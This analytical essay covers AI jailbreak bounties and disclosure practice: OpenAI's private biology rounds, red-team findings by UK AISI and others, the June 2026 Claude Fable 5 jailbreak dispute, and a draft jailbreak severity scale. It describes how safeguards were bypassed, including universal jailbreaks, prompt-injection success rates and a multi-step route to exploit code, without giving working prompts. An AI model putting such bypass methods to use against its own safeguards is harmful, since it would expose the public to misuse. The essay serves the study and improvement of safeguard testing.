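The non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, completions (the model's answers), findings and communications. That seems broad enough to stop a winner from announcing the win and other entrants from describing what they tried and for how long. CIRG, the cryptographers' review group, has asked AI companies for such reports of failed attempts.

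Vetting helps with Schneier's complaint that nobody knows who enters a cracking contest or whether they have any skill. OpenAI does know, because applicants for the GPT-5 round had to submit a track record and a 150-word plan. It could report how many experts it accepted and their fields without naming anyone.

Even the current scope is partly private. OpenAI said in July that it would tell its researchers about future changes. Its public page still lists no model later than GPT-5.6, so outsiders cannot tell whether the $50,000 offer covers GPT-6 Astra.

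### Secrecy in biology

Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. Publishing the questions would show which knowledge OpenAI's experts consider most useful for making a biological weapon. A winning entry would contain dangerous answers and a prompt that would probably work on the live product until OpenAI blocked it.

Blocking one prompt may also leave close variants working, so an old jailbreak can help people find new ones. Google can publish most Chrome flaws 14 weeks after fixing them because the fix normally removes the flaw. By contrast, after UK AISI reported jailbreaks of GPT-5.6's safeguards against hacking, OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate them, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

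Keeping the questions private also protects the test. If they were public, attackers could practice on them, and a developer could train its safeguards to block those questions without getting better at blocking others.

These arguments justify hiding questions, prompts and answers, but not the number of entrants, the hours they spent, the best score or whether OpenAI paid anyone. Anthropic published most of those figures for its 2024 and February 2025 offers, and critics used them to find weaknesses in its claims. A company might want to avoid such criticism, or headlines about a jailbreak, and a non-disclosure agreement is just as effective for that.

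OpenAI could also commit to its secret questions and grading rules in advance by publishing digital fingerprints of them, as Microsoft did with the SIKE answers before anyone had found them. It could mix in some random text before making the fingerprints so that nobody could guess the contents. An auditor could later check that OpenAI had not changed the questions or rules after seeing the entries. None of the announcements includes such a fingerprint.

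### What other testing found

OpenAI publishes more about tests by people it invites or hires. Its GPT-5.5 system card reports that persistent experts could get the model itself to give dangerous biological answers, but that a separate classifier caught the most serious jailbreaks. According to OpenAI, the launched version blocked every severe jailbreak that the testers had found and verified. The card doesn't give the hours spent or the number of attempts made in the biology tests.

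OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is more informative about the next model. Four private firms began testing on June 3, 2026, and continued for more than a month. Unlike real attackers, they could read the reasoning of the AI system that monitors conversations and see in real time how the classifiers had labeled each exchange. OpenAI says it mitigated everything these firms found before launch.

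The company also ran automated searches for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's A100 chip, or about 80 years on a single chip. OpenAI tested the best jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. With blocking turned off, the model succeeded on 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the attack barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI added mitigations. The 0% result applies only to that jailbreak, and another could succeed more often.

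UK AISI found universal jailbreaks of the hacking safeguards in every round of testing up to the launch of GPT-5.6, often within hours. It had needed six hours to find one for GPT-5.5. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these failures. Because it did, it seems less likely that the bounty results are missing because of a general policy of silence. But these failures concern hacking, and the biological safeguards may be stronger or weaker.

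The best public figures on biology come from SecureBio, a group that tests AI models for biological risks. Its BioTIER test checks whether a model refuses high-risk requests and answers harmless ones. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the flagship GPT-5.6 model refused 66% of the high-risk requests and answered 99% of the harmless ones. The best models refuse over 90% of the high-risk requests.

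OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports SecureBio's results for the newer model, which refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio wanted blocked and answered 95.3% of the harmless ones. The share of high-risk requests that got through fell by about half, but refusals of harmless requests rose from about 1% to 4.7%. A bounty would have measured at most the first of these changes.

BioTIER seems to test how the safeguards sort undisguised requests. If so, about a third of the requests that SecureBio wanted GPT-5.6 to refuse got through without a jailbreak. This figure may overstate the problem, because SecureBio and OpenAI may disagree about which requests the model should refuse, and SecureBio noted that the answers varied in how risky they were. The bounty questions presumably concern more dangerous material, which the safeguards may block more reliably, but only people who have seen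 the questions can check this.

The Astra card also reports that four private firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required that it unlock blocked behavior while keeping the model's abilities. This null result is evidence because it comes from known attackers with more access than an ordinary user, but it would be stronger if OpenAI had also published how many hours the firms worked.

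### Programs that exclude jailbreaks

Large software companies have mostly decided not to pay for jailbreaks. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google left jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment problems out of the program it launched in October 2025. Google still wants people to report them, but it does not believe a vulnerability rewards program is the right place for problems with a model's content. By the time of the launch, it had paid more than $430,000 for reports of flaws in its AI products.

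Two years earlier, Google (2023) had included a related test of uplift in the rules it set in advance. It excluded uses of an AI product that enabled no harm beyond what other tools already allowed, such as getting an answer to a harmful question when the answer was available online.

Microsoft says the bounty for its Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant normally pays nothing for prompt injections that have no security impact on anyone except the attacker. The listed exclusions do not mention jailbreaks as such, but a user who gets Copilot to give a forbidden answer has usually not affected anyone else's account or data. Microsoft explains the exclusion only briefly, but it follows the usual logic of a security bounty, which pays for finding ways to harm other users and does not cover harm someone might do later with what they learned.

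The two companies' rules can also leave a researcher who jailbreaks an OpenAI model without a bounty program to report it to. For its main Copilot bounty, Microsoft asks people to report flaws in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI, but OpenAI's public program excludes jailbreaks and its private one requires an invitation.

OpenAI (2026) launched that public program, the Safety Bug Bounty, on March 25. It pays for reports of ways to make OpenAI's agents take harmful actions, leaks of the company's proprietary information, and ways around its account restrictions. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks and refers researchers to its private biology rounds. It may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps."

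Vendors buy bug reports so they can fix the bugs, but a jailbreak report often leads to another round of training, which may not stop the next variation. This probably explains much of the industry's reluctance to pay for jailbreaks. OpenAI buys only universal jailbreaks, and only from selected people. That keeps the number of reports manageable, but it means there is no standing offer for a member of the public who finds a serious biological jailbreak.

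To qualify for the Safety Bug Bounty, a prompt injection that hijacks a user's agent must work at least 50% of the time, a rule that suits intermittent failures.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify the number of trials, and the threshold is hard to interpret without one. An attack that works 30% of the time has about a 15% chance of reaching the threshold in ten trials, but almost no chance in 100. The rule also excludes attacks that could do a lot of damage, since an injection that works one time in ten would still hijack about 100 agents if it reached 1,000.

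The top reward is a modest $7,500, according to Kovacs, for severe and consistently reproducible problems reported with clear recommendations. OpenAI decides the amount. Pogorelec (2026) reported in November, in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, that the company pays up to $172,000 for exceptional software flaws. The difference gives researchers a strong reason to spend their time on ordinary software.

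### Public contests

A contest can publish nearly everything if a successful attack is harmless. In 2018 Tom Brown, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues proposed such a contest in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*. Defenders would submit a program that sorted pictures into birds and bicycles, and an attacker would win by finding a picture that the program confidently mislabeled. Attackers could use any picture, provided that people agreed on what it showed, whereas earlier research had mostly limited them to tiny changes to an existing image.

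That meant anyone could confirm the program's error by looking at a winning picture of a bird, running the program and seeing it output "bicycle." The program could abstain when it was unsure, but it had to classify enough ordinary pictures correctly, so a defender could not win by submitting a program that always abstained. Anthropic's 2024 bounty had no such requirement.

The organizers also planned a prize for defenders, which hardly any later offer has included. They intended to start the paid contest once defenders had convincingly beaten a fixed set of warm-up attacks. The paid stage does not seem to have opened, which would mean the contest never produced a prize result. Its design is still one of the clearest examples of precommitment in machine learning, though it dealt with a much easier case than biology because almost anyone can tell whether a picture shows a bicycle.

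Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran a much larger contest with UK AISI in spring 2025. Participants tried to get 22 AI agents to break rules in 44 simulated situations, for example by revealing private data or making forbidden payments. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* that more than 60,000 of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded.

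Because the organizers published attempts as well as successes, readers can calculate a success rate of about one in 30. An attacker with that average chance, making 100 independent attempts, would succeed at least once about 97% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and success rates varied widely between participants and between agents. Still, these two totals give readers more information about failure rates than all four of OpenAI's biology announcements. The contest provides little evidence about biological safeguards, though, because breaking a rule in a simulated office is a different task from getting accurate instructions for making a weapon.

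The newest models resist prompt injection much better, at least in their developers' own tests. OpenAI used an automated attacker that hid instructions in material an agent would read, and the share of attacks the agent resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one successful attack would fall from about 98% to 19%. An attacker who can make thousands of attempts would still expect to succeed several times at the new rate. OpenAI also tested Astra with Gray Swan in the IPI (indirect prompt injection) Arena.

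## The June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it said that testers in an outside bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. Three days later, after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it for everyone. The two findings are compatible, because a model can withstand every universal jailbreak testers try and still fail on particular tasks. The dispute was mostly about how serious such a failure is and who gets to decide.

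### The claims at launch

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Fable 5's new classifiers covered hacking as well as biology and chemistry. When they flag a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said this happened in less than 5% of sessions. It had made the classifiers stricter than it would have liked so it could release the model sooner.

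The launch post reported that the bounty had produced no universal jailbreaks, but gave no other results from it. The model's system card included more. According to SC Media, participants made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks that worked on specific tasks, which Anthropic described as simpler and more "dual-use," meaning useful to defenders as well as attackers. A separate private bounty drew 2,000 submissions and produced no jailbreaks. The firm 10a Labs spent 20 hours trying to create ransomware with Opus 4.8 behind Fable's safeguards, and failed.

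UK AISI did better, having "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing, according to Anthropic's launch post. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites the system card for a stronger version, in which UK AISI had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks where the model works as an agent.

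Whether that counts as universal depends on how many kinds of task it unlocked. At launch, Anthropic said only that outside testing organizations had found no universal jailbreak for "long-form agentic tasks." In its June 12 statement, it dropped this qualification and said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Either way, a specialist team seems to have got further in a few days than the bounty's participants did in 1,000 hours, so the bounty was a poor guide to how long an expert attacker would need.

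### The first disputed jailbreak

Within two days of the release, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 and posted screenshots of answers on subjects including hacking, chemistry and explosives. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic questioned where the outputs came from and how useful they were. The company also argued that Pliny had overcome only the model's own refusals, not the classifiers. It said it had found no sign in recent usage that anyone had got past the classifiers to produce truly dangerous material.

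Screenshots are weak evidence here because an answer in a Fable 5 session may come from Opus 4.8, which takes over when a classifier is triggered. This could explain why Anthropic said that some of the outputs were not Fable's. The company has the records that would show which model produced them, but it is also defending its own product, and outsiders could not check either side's account.

### The order and the withdrawal

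On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon called administration officials to share a report on how its researchers had jailbroken Claude Fable 5, according to an article summarized in Feedbagel's *Amazon alert leads White House to force takedown of Anthropic's Fable 5*. Amazon sells access to Claude through its cloud service and belongs to Project Glasswing, the group of partners that Anthropic trusts with its less restricted models.

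Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 p.m. the next day. It covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and applied to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. CNAS describes the order as the government's first use of export controls to restrict an AI model.

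The government's reasons are known only in outline, and its letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials said the jailbreak came from a "highly credible trusted partner," and CNAS reports that they issued the order after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. Gadget Review, citing the Washington Examiner, adds that the White House wanted Anthropic to find, patch and report jailbreaks itself because the government did not have the staff to search every commercial model continuously.

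That position is partly persuasive. Anthropic knew its own system best and had warned that a model with these hacking abilities would be dangerous without safeguards. An official who received a credible report that the safeguards had failed could reasonably want the model offline until someone had checked. But this is a better argument for a short pause than for an order with no stated finding and no published test for lifting it.

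Anthropic objected the same day. It had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 identified a few minor, already known software flaws, and it said other public models could find them without any jailbreak. It called the finding narrow and warned that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt" new releases by every leading company.

### What the Amazon report contained

The fullest independent account comes from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic asked her to review the report (Fortune, 2026). She told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

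In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris wrote that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused one request about this code but helped with another, and after several manual steps the researchers had scripts for testing whether the repairs worked. She did not consider this a bypass. Defenders constantly need to fix flaws and test the fixes, and she argued that removing that ability would make the model worse at defense. She also noted that rival models had fewer safeguards and had, or would soon have, almost the same abilities, and that US export controls could not reach the foreign ones.

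More than a hundred security experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to Techzine. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had signed it without reading the report. The letter is therefore evidence of how much defenders value such models, but not of how serious the jailbreak was.

Given Moussouris's account, people could still disagree about whether this was a "jailbreak." Fable 5 had refused one of the requests, so its safeguards were apparently meant to stop some of this work, but the researchers got the work done anyway. Anthropic later called the technique a way of "bypassing" the safeguards. Someone could accept that description and still agree with her that the result was harmless.

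On June 30 Anthropic disclosed that in one case in the report, the model had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic said every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, which is a good reason to think attackers gained little. But in a post published after the model's return, Anthropic listed exploit development as "high-risk" activity that its classifiers should block. It made an exception for finding flaws that other models can also find, but not for writing exploits. By that standard the classifiers should probably have blocked this output, even though other models could produce it.

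### Whether the definition changed

A company that calls a jailbreak "narrow" after the fact may seem to be changing what counts as a failure. Anthropic has a partial answer, because it defined a universal jailbreak in a footnote to its launch post and contrasted it with "more minor" ones. The archived copy with the footnote dates from after the launch, so it cannot prove that the footnote was there on June 9. However, the only edit Anthropic noted was a credit for some biology data, and the main text already stated the bounty result in terms of universal jailbreaks.

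| Date | Universal jailbreak | Lesser jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Lets a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards | "More minor": works only in very limited contexts, or takes extra effort to adapt to each new situation |
| June 12 | Gets past the safeguards very broadly and unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities | "Non-universal": draws out some hacking information in specific circumstances |
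| June 30 | Unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviors | "Narrow harmful": unlocks a specific harmful behavior. "Minor": reaches the safety margin, or sometimes ambiguous requests, but not the core harmful behaviors |

Anthropic's main claim did not change. Before anyone objected, Anthropic had said it was reporting the absence of universal jailbreaks and that preventing them completely was probably impossible. The later definitions of "universal" are, if anything, slightly easier for an attacker to meet, since a jailbreak could unlock a wide range of harmful behavior without making every safeguard irrelevant.

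The treatment of everything else changed. On June 9 "minor" described how widely a jailbreak worked, and by June 30 it described how much harm the jailbreak could do. Suppose a prompt produced one devastating attack on one target and was useless for anything else. It would have been "more minor" under the first definition, but narrow and harmful under the later one. The later definition is better because it doesn't treat a dangerous result as trivial when the method is specialized.

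It also happened to suit the company. Anthropic had said at launch that its classifiers would block some harmless requests, but not that it would discount a jailbreak that unlocked only those. It explained this on June 30, when it placed all the jailbreaks reported so far, including Amazon's, in the minor category. In the launch post, Anthropic had used "jailbreaking" to mean getting around the safeguards, but in its reply to Pliny it had required a "true" jailbreak to also provide meaningful help with a high-risk activity.

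The baseline for uplift also became more demanding. At launch, Anthropic described uplift as help that attackers could not get from other sources, such as a search engine. In the dispute, it compared Fable 5 with other advanced AI models. The launch wording allows this, but a jailbreak has to unlock far more to provide uplift over GPT-5.5 than over a search engine.

Anthropic had set a category in advance but had not published a test for it. The footnote lists no tasks or success rate and does not specify how much harm would make a lesser jailbreak matter. The government had not published a standard either. If both had named a threshold before June 9, they could have spent the following weeks testing Amazon's prompts against it.

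### Counting the jailbreaks that still worked

Other critics paid less attention to how Anthropic classified jailbreaks. Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that people had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks within days, and did not distinguish between minor and universal jailbreaks.

0DIN, which runs a bounty program for AI flaws and sells testing tools, tries its catalog of known jailbreaks on each new model. Hall (2026), who works for the firm, reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 11 of them worked on Fable 5 before Anthropic shut the model off, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7.

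This method has an advantage over arguing about definitions, because 0DIN had assembled the catalog before Fable 5 came out and Anthropic had no say in what counted. It also shows that Anthropic made a large improvement, with an 88% drop from one model to the next. Hall treats 11 as a minimum because the shutdown cut the testing short.

But Hall does not give the size of the catalog or describe what the 11 jailbreaks unlocked. One of Anthropic's outside partners had tried 30 public jailbreak techniques on single requests for help with cyberattacks, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. Both results could be correct if 0DIN's successes involved other subjects or longer conversations. A catalog of old attacks also can't show how a model will handle new ones, and developers have had time to train against the old ones.

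### The model's return

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected US organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 came back the next day, after nearly three weeks offline. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written to the company citing "significant progress" in the talks. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks.

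The new classifier Anthropic trained to block the Amazon technique also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and the company did not say how many more. Within days, users complained that coding tasks had become more restricted and that Fable 5 would not answer basic biology questions.

Moussouris had predicted that any attempted fix would weaken the model for defense. She seems to have been largely right, though Anthropic did block the particular technique. By Anthropic's own account, the technique had exposed only routine defensive work that many weaker models could do. If so, the new classifier prevented very little harm and made the product worse for programmers. Its most obvious benefit was political, since it gave officials a reason to lift the controls.

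Anthropic added that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. CAISI is a testing body within the US Commerce Department, which had issued the order. If Anthropic described the researchers' view accurately, the department's own specialists thought well of the safeguards in place when it acted.

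### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic concluded that the industry needed an agreed way to rate jailbreaks and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale covers only hacking and scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same thing | The output is as good as an expert's, or makes experts much faster, with severe consequences if misused |
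| Breadth of capability gain | It works on a single software flaw | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The rater adds the four scores and converts the total into a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad or well known it is.

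Anthropic can raise the calculated level but cannot lower it. It can do so, for example, if the jailbreak exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if an attacker could combine the jailbreak with other open problems. This precommitment is useful because a company under pressure will usually want to argue a rating down. However, the protection is only as reliable as the four original scores, which also depend on judgment.

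Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have received a serious rating. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the rating falls to CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects it and the capability gain is zero.

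Unlike a CJS rating, a CVSS base score for a software flaw does not depend on what other tools can find, so Log4Shell's score of 10 did not fall as scanners learned to spot it. Both approaches make sense for their purpose, because an unpatched server is just as exposed when many tools can find the flaw, but one more tool that can find it adds little risk. A CJS rating needs a date, though, and somebody has to repeat the comparison as other tools improve.

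Judging each model against the others could understate the overall danger. If several companies release models with the same dangerous ability, a jailbreak of any one of them could score low because attackers can use the rest. Every company could then report mild jailbreaks while the overall danger grew. The score should depend partly on whether the other models give the same help freely or only after being jailbroken themselves, and a rater would need to check this.

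The discoverability axis also makes a jailbreak's rating depend on what its finder does. A jailbreak scores zero on that axis if a trusted researcher reports it in confidence, and the maximum once it is public. This is sensible for deciding how urgently to respond, but misleading as a description of how well the safeguard worked, because publication does not make the original failure any worse.

The Amazon report would probably rate CJS-0 on this scale if Anthropic was right about what other models could do. Anthropic wrote the scale after the dispute, and it favors Anthropic's side. This doesn't make the scale wrong, but it is a reason to have someone else do the scoring. CNAS proposed that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce reported jailbreaks, test them on many companies' models and rate them. The four axes CNAS proposed overlap heavily with Anthropic's. The main difference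 is "depth," which measures whether a jailbreak keeps working beyond a single exchange, in long tasks that the model carries out as an agent. UK AISI's work on Fable 5 would have scored higher on depth as it progressed, without necessarily becoming easier to use or more widely known.

Anthropic's published version of the scale is still marked as an early draft.

### Reports after the return

Anthropic also opened a HackerOne program for researchers to submit possible hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5, and said it was setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. In its announcements, Anthropic promises to review submissions but does not mention a reward. The program at least gives people a place to report jailbreaks that aren't universal, and Amazon's researchers might have used it.

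A July claim of a universal jailbreak is hard to assess because the claimant withheld the prompt. A trusted tester could check such a claim privately by trying the prompt on tasks the claimant has not seen, and then publish the score.

Private reporting also depends on the company following up. On December 5, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) relayed a complaint from a researcher. In July, the researcher and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute had described seven ways to jailbreak large language models, two of which worked on Claude. The researcher reported both, and Anthropic marked them "resolved." A few days before the company's stock market debut, the researcher tried one again with the same prompts and found that it still worked. The researcher says Anthropic did not answer messages about it.

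This account comes from only one side of the dispute. The answers concerned drugs, firebombs and uranium enrichment, so the CJS scale would not cover them. The complaint also doesn't establish that Fable 5 has a universal jailbreak. But "resolved" should mean something that can be checked. One success after a fix could be bad luck, and the company could settle the matter by rerunning the reported prompts a few hundred times and telling the researcher how many attempts succeeded.

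## What carries over to AI safeguards and what does not

Cryptographers, software vendors and AI companies have all paid strangers to try to prove them wrong, but they have differed a good deal in what they accepted as proof, who judged it and how much they told the public afterward.

| Case | Failure condition | Judge | Witness | Top reward | Who could enter | What the sponsor published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
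| RSA, 1991–2007 | Factor a number | Anyone | Two primes | $200,000 | Anyone | The numbers and the prizes |
| DES, 1997–1999 | Find a key | Anyone | The key | $10,000 | Anyone | The messages and the rules |
| Telegram, 2013–2015 | Read a secret message | Telegram | The secret text | $300,000 | Anyone | Code, protocol and, after the second contest, a way to see the keys |
| SIKE, 2021–2022 | Solve a small version | Anyone | The answer, which matches a published fingerprint | $50,000 | Anyone | Problems, code and fingerprints |
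| Pwn2Own, 2026 | Take over a target | ZDI | An attack that works on stage | $300,000 | Registered contestants, with limited places | Rules, prices and results |
| Chrome's MiraclePtr | Exploit a flaw that MiraclePtr covers | Google | A test case that engineers can rerun | $250,128 | Anyone | Rules, and most reports 14 weeks after a fix |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Answer ten questions with one jailbreak | An AI grader and Anthropic | Prompts and graded answers | $15,000 | 405 invited people | Totals and a few redacted examples |
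| Anthropic, February 2025 | Answer eight questions | An AI grader and Anthropic | Prompts and graded answers | $20,000 | Anyone | Totals, winners and grading errors |
| OpenAI, 2025–2026 | Answer five or ten questions with one prompt | OpenAI | Prompts and graded answers | $50,000 | Vetted applicants under a non-disclosure agreement | The terms |

Every sponsor in the table tested less than its users cared about. RSA's users also needed protection against forged signatures, Telegram's needed protection against a dishonest server, and OpenAI's April 2026 round covered one model in one desktop program. People usually learned more from a prize that somebody won than from an unclaimed one, and Schneier's reasons for distrusting unclaimed prizes apply to every row.

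None of the sponsors could prove its claim mathematically, either; nobody has proved, for example, that factoring is hard. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, showed under standard cryptographic assumptions that no efficient filter can protect certain AI models, though they concede that the models in their proof may behave in contrived ways. Confidence in a safeguard therefore has to come from failed attacks, and the failure of weak attacks is little evidence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger attacks, adapted to each defense, got past published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

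### Grading an answer

Anyone can check a claimed solution to a factoring challenge by multiplying the two primes, but no such calculation can establish whether a model's answer is dangerous. Testing the answer by following its instructions would be unsafe.

The judges of an AI bug bounty at the 2024 DEF CON hacking conference repeatedly had difficulty deciding whether an answer was harmful. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the harm sometimes depended on what the user meant to do with the answer, and that laws and taboos differ between cultures. The judges could consult legal experts, but they also had to rely on what they had studied outside computing to decide, for example, whether a chemical formula described something dangerous or illegal.

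The result also depends on the choice of questions. In Anthropic's 2024 round, Sharma and colleagues counted over 30 reports with a passing answer to the easiest of the ten questions and only four with a passing answer to the hardest. A universal jailbreak had to work on all ten, so one or two hard questions could decide the result. A slightly different list might have produced a winner against the same classifiers.

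Software bounties also need judgment, but usually later in the process than jailbreak bounties do. Google's panel sets payments at its discretion, and Apple decides whether an attacker could plausibly exploit a crash. At Pwn2Own, everyone can see that the calculator has opened, and people then argue about how much the flaw matters. With a jailbreak, they may have to argue about whether the safeguard failed at all.

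Sponsors could make arguments over grading fairer. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026), Rich Barton-Cooper, who has reported jailbreaks to AI companies, and Adam Gleave, who runs the testing group FAR.AI, ask companies to publish grading rules detailed enough for an outside specialist to apply, and to let researchers appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only if its leadership signed off, and it would have to include those cases in public statistics. Companies could still use their judgment, but grading every jailbreak down would embarrass them.

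### A defense that keeps changing

RSA-2048 has not changed since 2001, so all the failed attempts to factor it since then concern the same target. AI safeguards rarely go unchanged for that long. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports bounty results for four classifier systems guarding three different models, and a null result for one system is weak evidence about the next.

Even the way a company connects the parts of a system can change the outcome. The DEF CON target combined a language model called OLMo with a separate filter called WildGuard. While processing reports, the judges discovered that their setup was more permissive than they had expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, instead of inserting a refusal directly. Participants did not know about this design, which made the system easier to jailbreak.

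A company may also sell one model with several sets of safeguards. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* therefore recommends reporting on each major deployment separately. By that standard, a bounty on GPT-5.5 in Codex provides little evidence about the model's safeguards in other deployments.

Ordinary software also changes constantly, and vendors handle this by keeping their bounties open. An AI company can do the same, and OpenAI's biology program has had no end date since July 2026. But a Chrome update leaves most of the browser's code unchanged, whereas retraining a classifier can change its response to any prompt. An AI company would therefore have to rerun the old winning attacks on every new version to know whether earlier fixes still worked.

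### Fixing one jailbreak

After Google's engineers fix a flaw in Chrome, they can rerun the researcher's test case to check that it no longer works. Rerunning a jailbreak after a fix shows less, because a reworded version may still succeed. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that flaws in machine-learning models can be easy to exploit but are often harder to pin down than software flaws, because data shapes the models more than a programmer's logic does.

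People disagree about how bad this problem is. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, which is one reason it doesn't pay bounties for reporting them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, pointing out that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples.

In Anthropic's retraining experiment, training on earlier attacks blocked most of the later ones that had beaten the old classifier. This is some evidence that retraining protects against new attacks, but the people who wrote the later attacks were trying to beat the old classifier, not the retrained one. A better test would pay people who know about the fix to get around it. Software vendors could use the same test, since their patches also sometimes miss close variants of an attack.

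### Letting harmless requests through

An AI company can make its model harder to jailbreak by refusing more requests, including legitimate ones, as Anthropic did with its 2024 prototype. A bounty that pays only for jailbreaks rewards the sponsor for doing this. RSA factoring challenges don't have this problem, because turning away legitimate messages doesn't make a number harder to factor.

The sponsor can fix much of the problem by adding a second condition. The bird-and-bicycle contest, for example, required programs to classify enough ordinary pictures correctly. GovAI similarly wants companies to report false refusals alongside other results, using shared benchmarks.

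Paying outsiders to find false refusals would probably be less effective. Participants at DEF CON could report any behavior that contradicted the model's documentation, but most tried to get harmful answers out of the model. People who enter hacking contests like to break into systems. A company can instead rely on a sample of its own traffic to measure false refusals, provided it publishes the figure for the version that the bounty tested.

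### Harm that other tools already allow

A cipher protects a particular secret, which stays private even if other people's messages are easy to read. An AI safeguard against biological misuse is meant to keep people from getting a certain kind of help, so it is worth less if they can get the same help elsewhere.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that, in tests of four leading models, the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300. An attacker who needs only one capable model will not spend months on Fable 5. A null result for one model could therefore be sound and still be weak evidence about whether such an attacker would succeed.

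Anthropic's severity scale gives a low rating to any jailbreak that unlocks only what other tools already provide. Similarly, ZDI pays less for a flaw the vendor already knew about.

The problem comes from using one score to answer two questions, whether a safeguard failed and how much the failure added to what attackers could already do. A company could report the two answers separately. A competitor's release of a poorly safeguarded model would then not change the first answer.

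### Evidence too dangerous to publish

Eric Lu could post a factor of RSA-260 on X without endangering anyone, but publishing a working biological jailbreak would be irresponsible because the prompt might give every reader access to the same dangerous answers. Most people therefore should not see the best evidence that a safeguard has failed.

As a partial solution, software researchers publish a flaw only after the vendor has had time to fix it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and UK AISI thought bounties could help with AI safeguards in a similar way.

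The AI programs have mostly kept the secrecy of bug bounties but not the publication of findings. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic's biology program forbids participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without the company's consent, and OpenAI's agreement is similarly broad. It is unclear whether participants who find a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may warn the other companies. Anthropic's newer program, for jailbreaks related to hacking, is much more open. Anyone can submit without a non-disclosure agreement, and researchers can tell other affected companies and eventually publish.

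Some companies have no working channel for reporting jailbreaks. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to the address that Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, gives for reporting model problems. The email included redacted evidence that the model had explained how to build a chemical weapon, but Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

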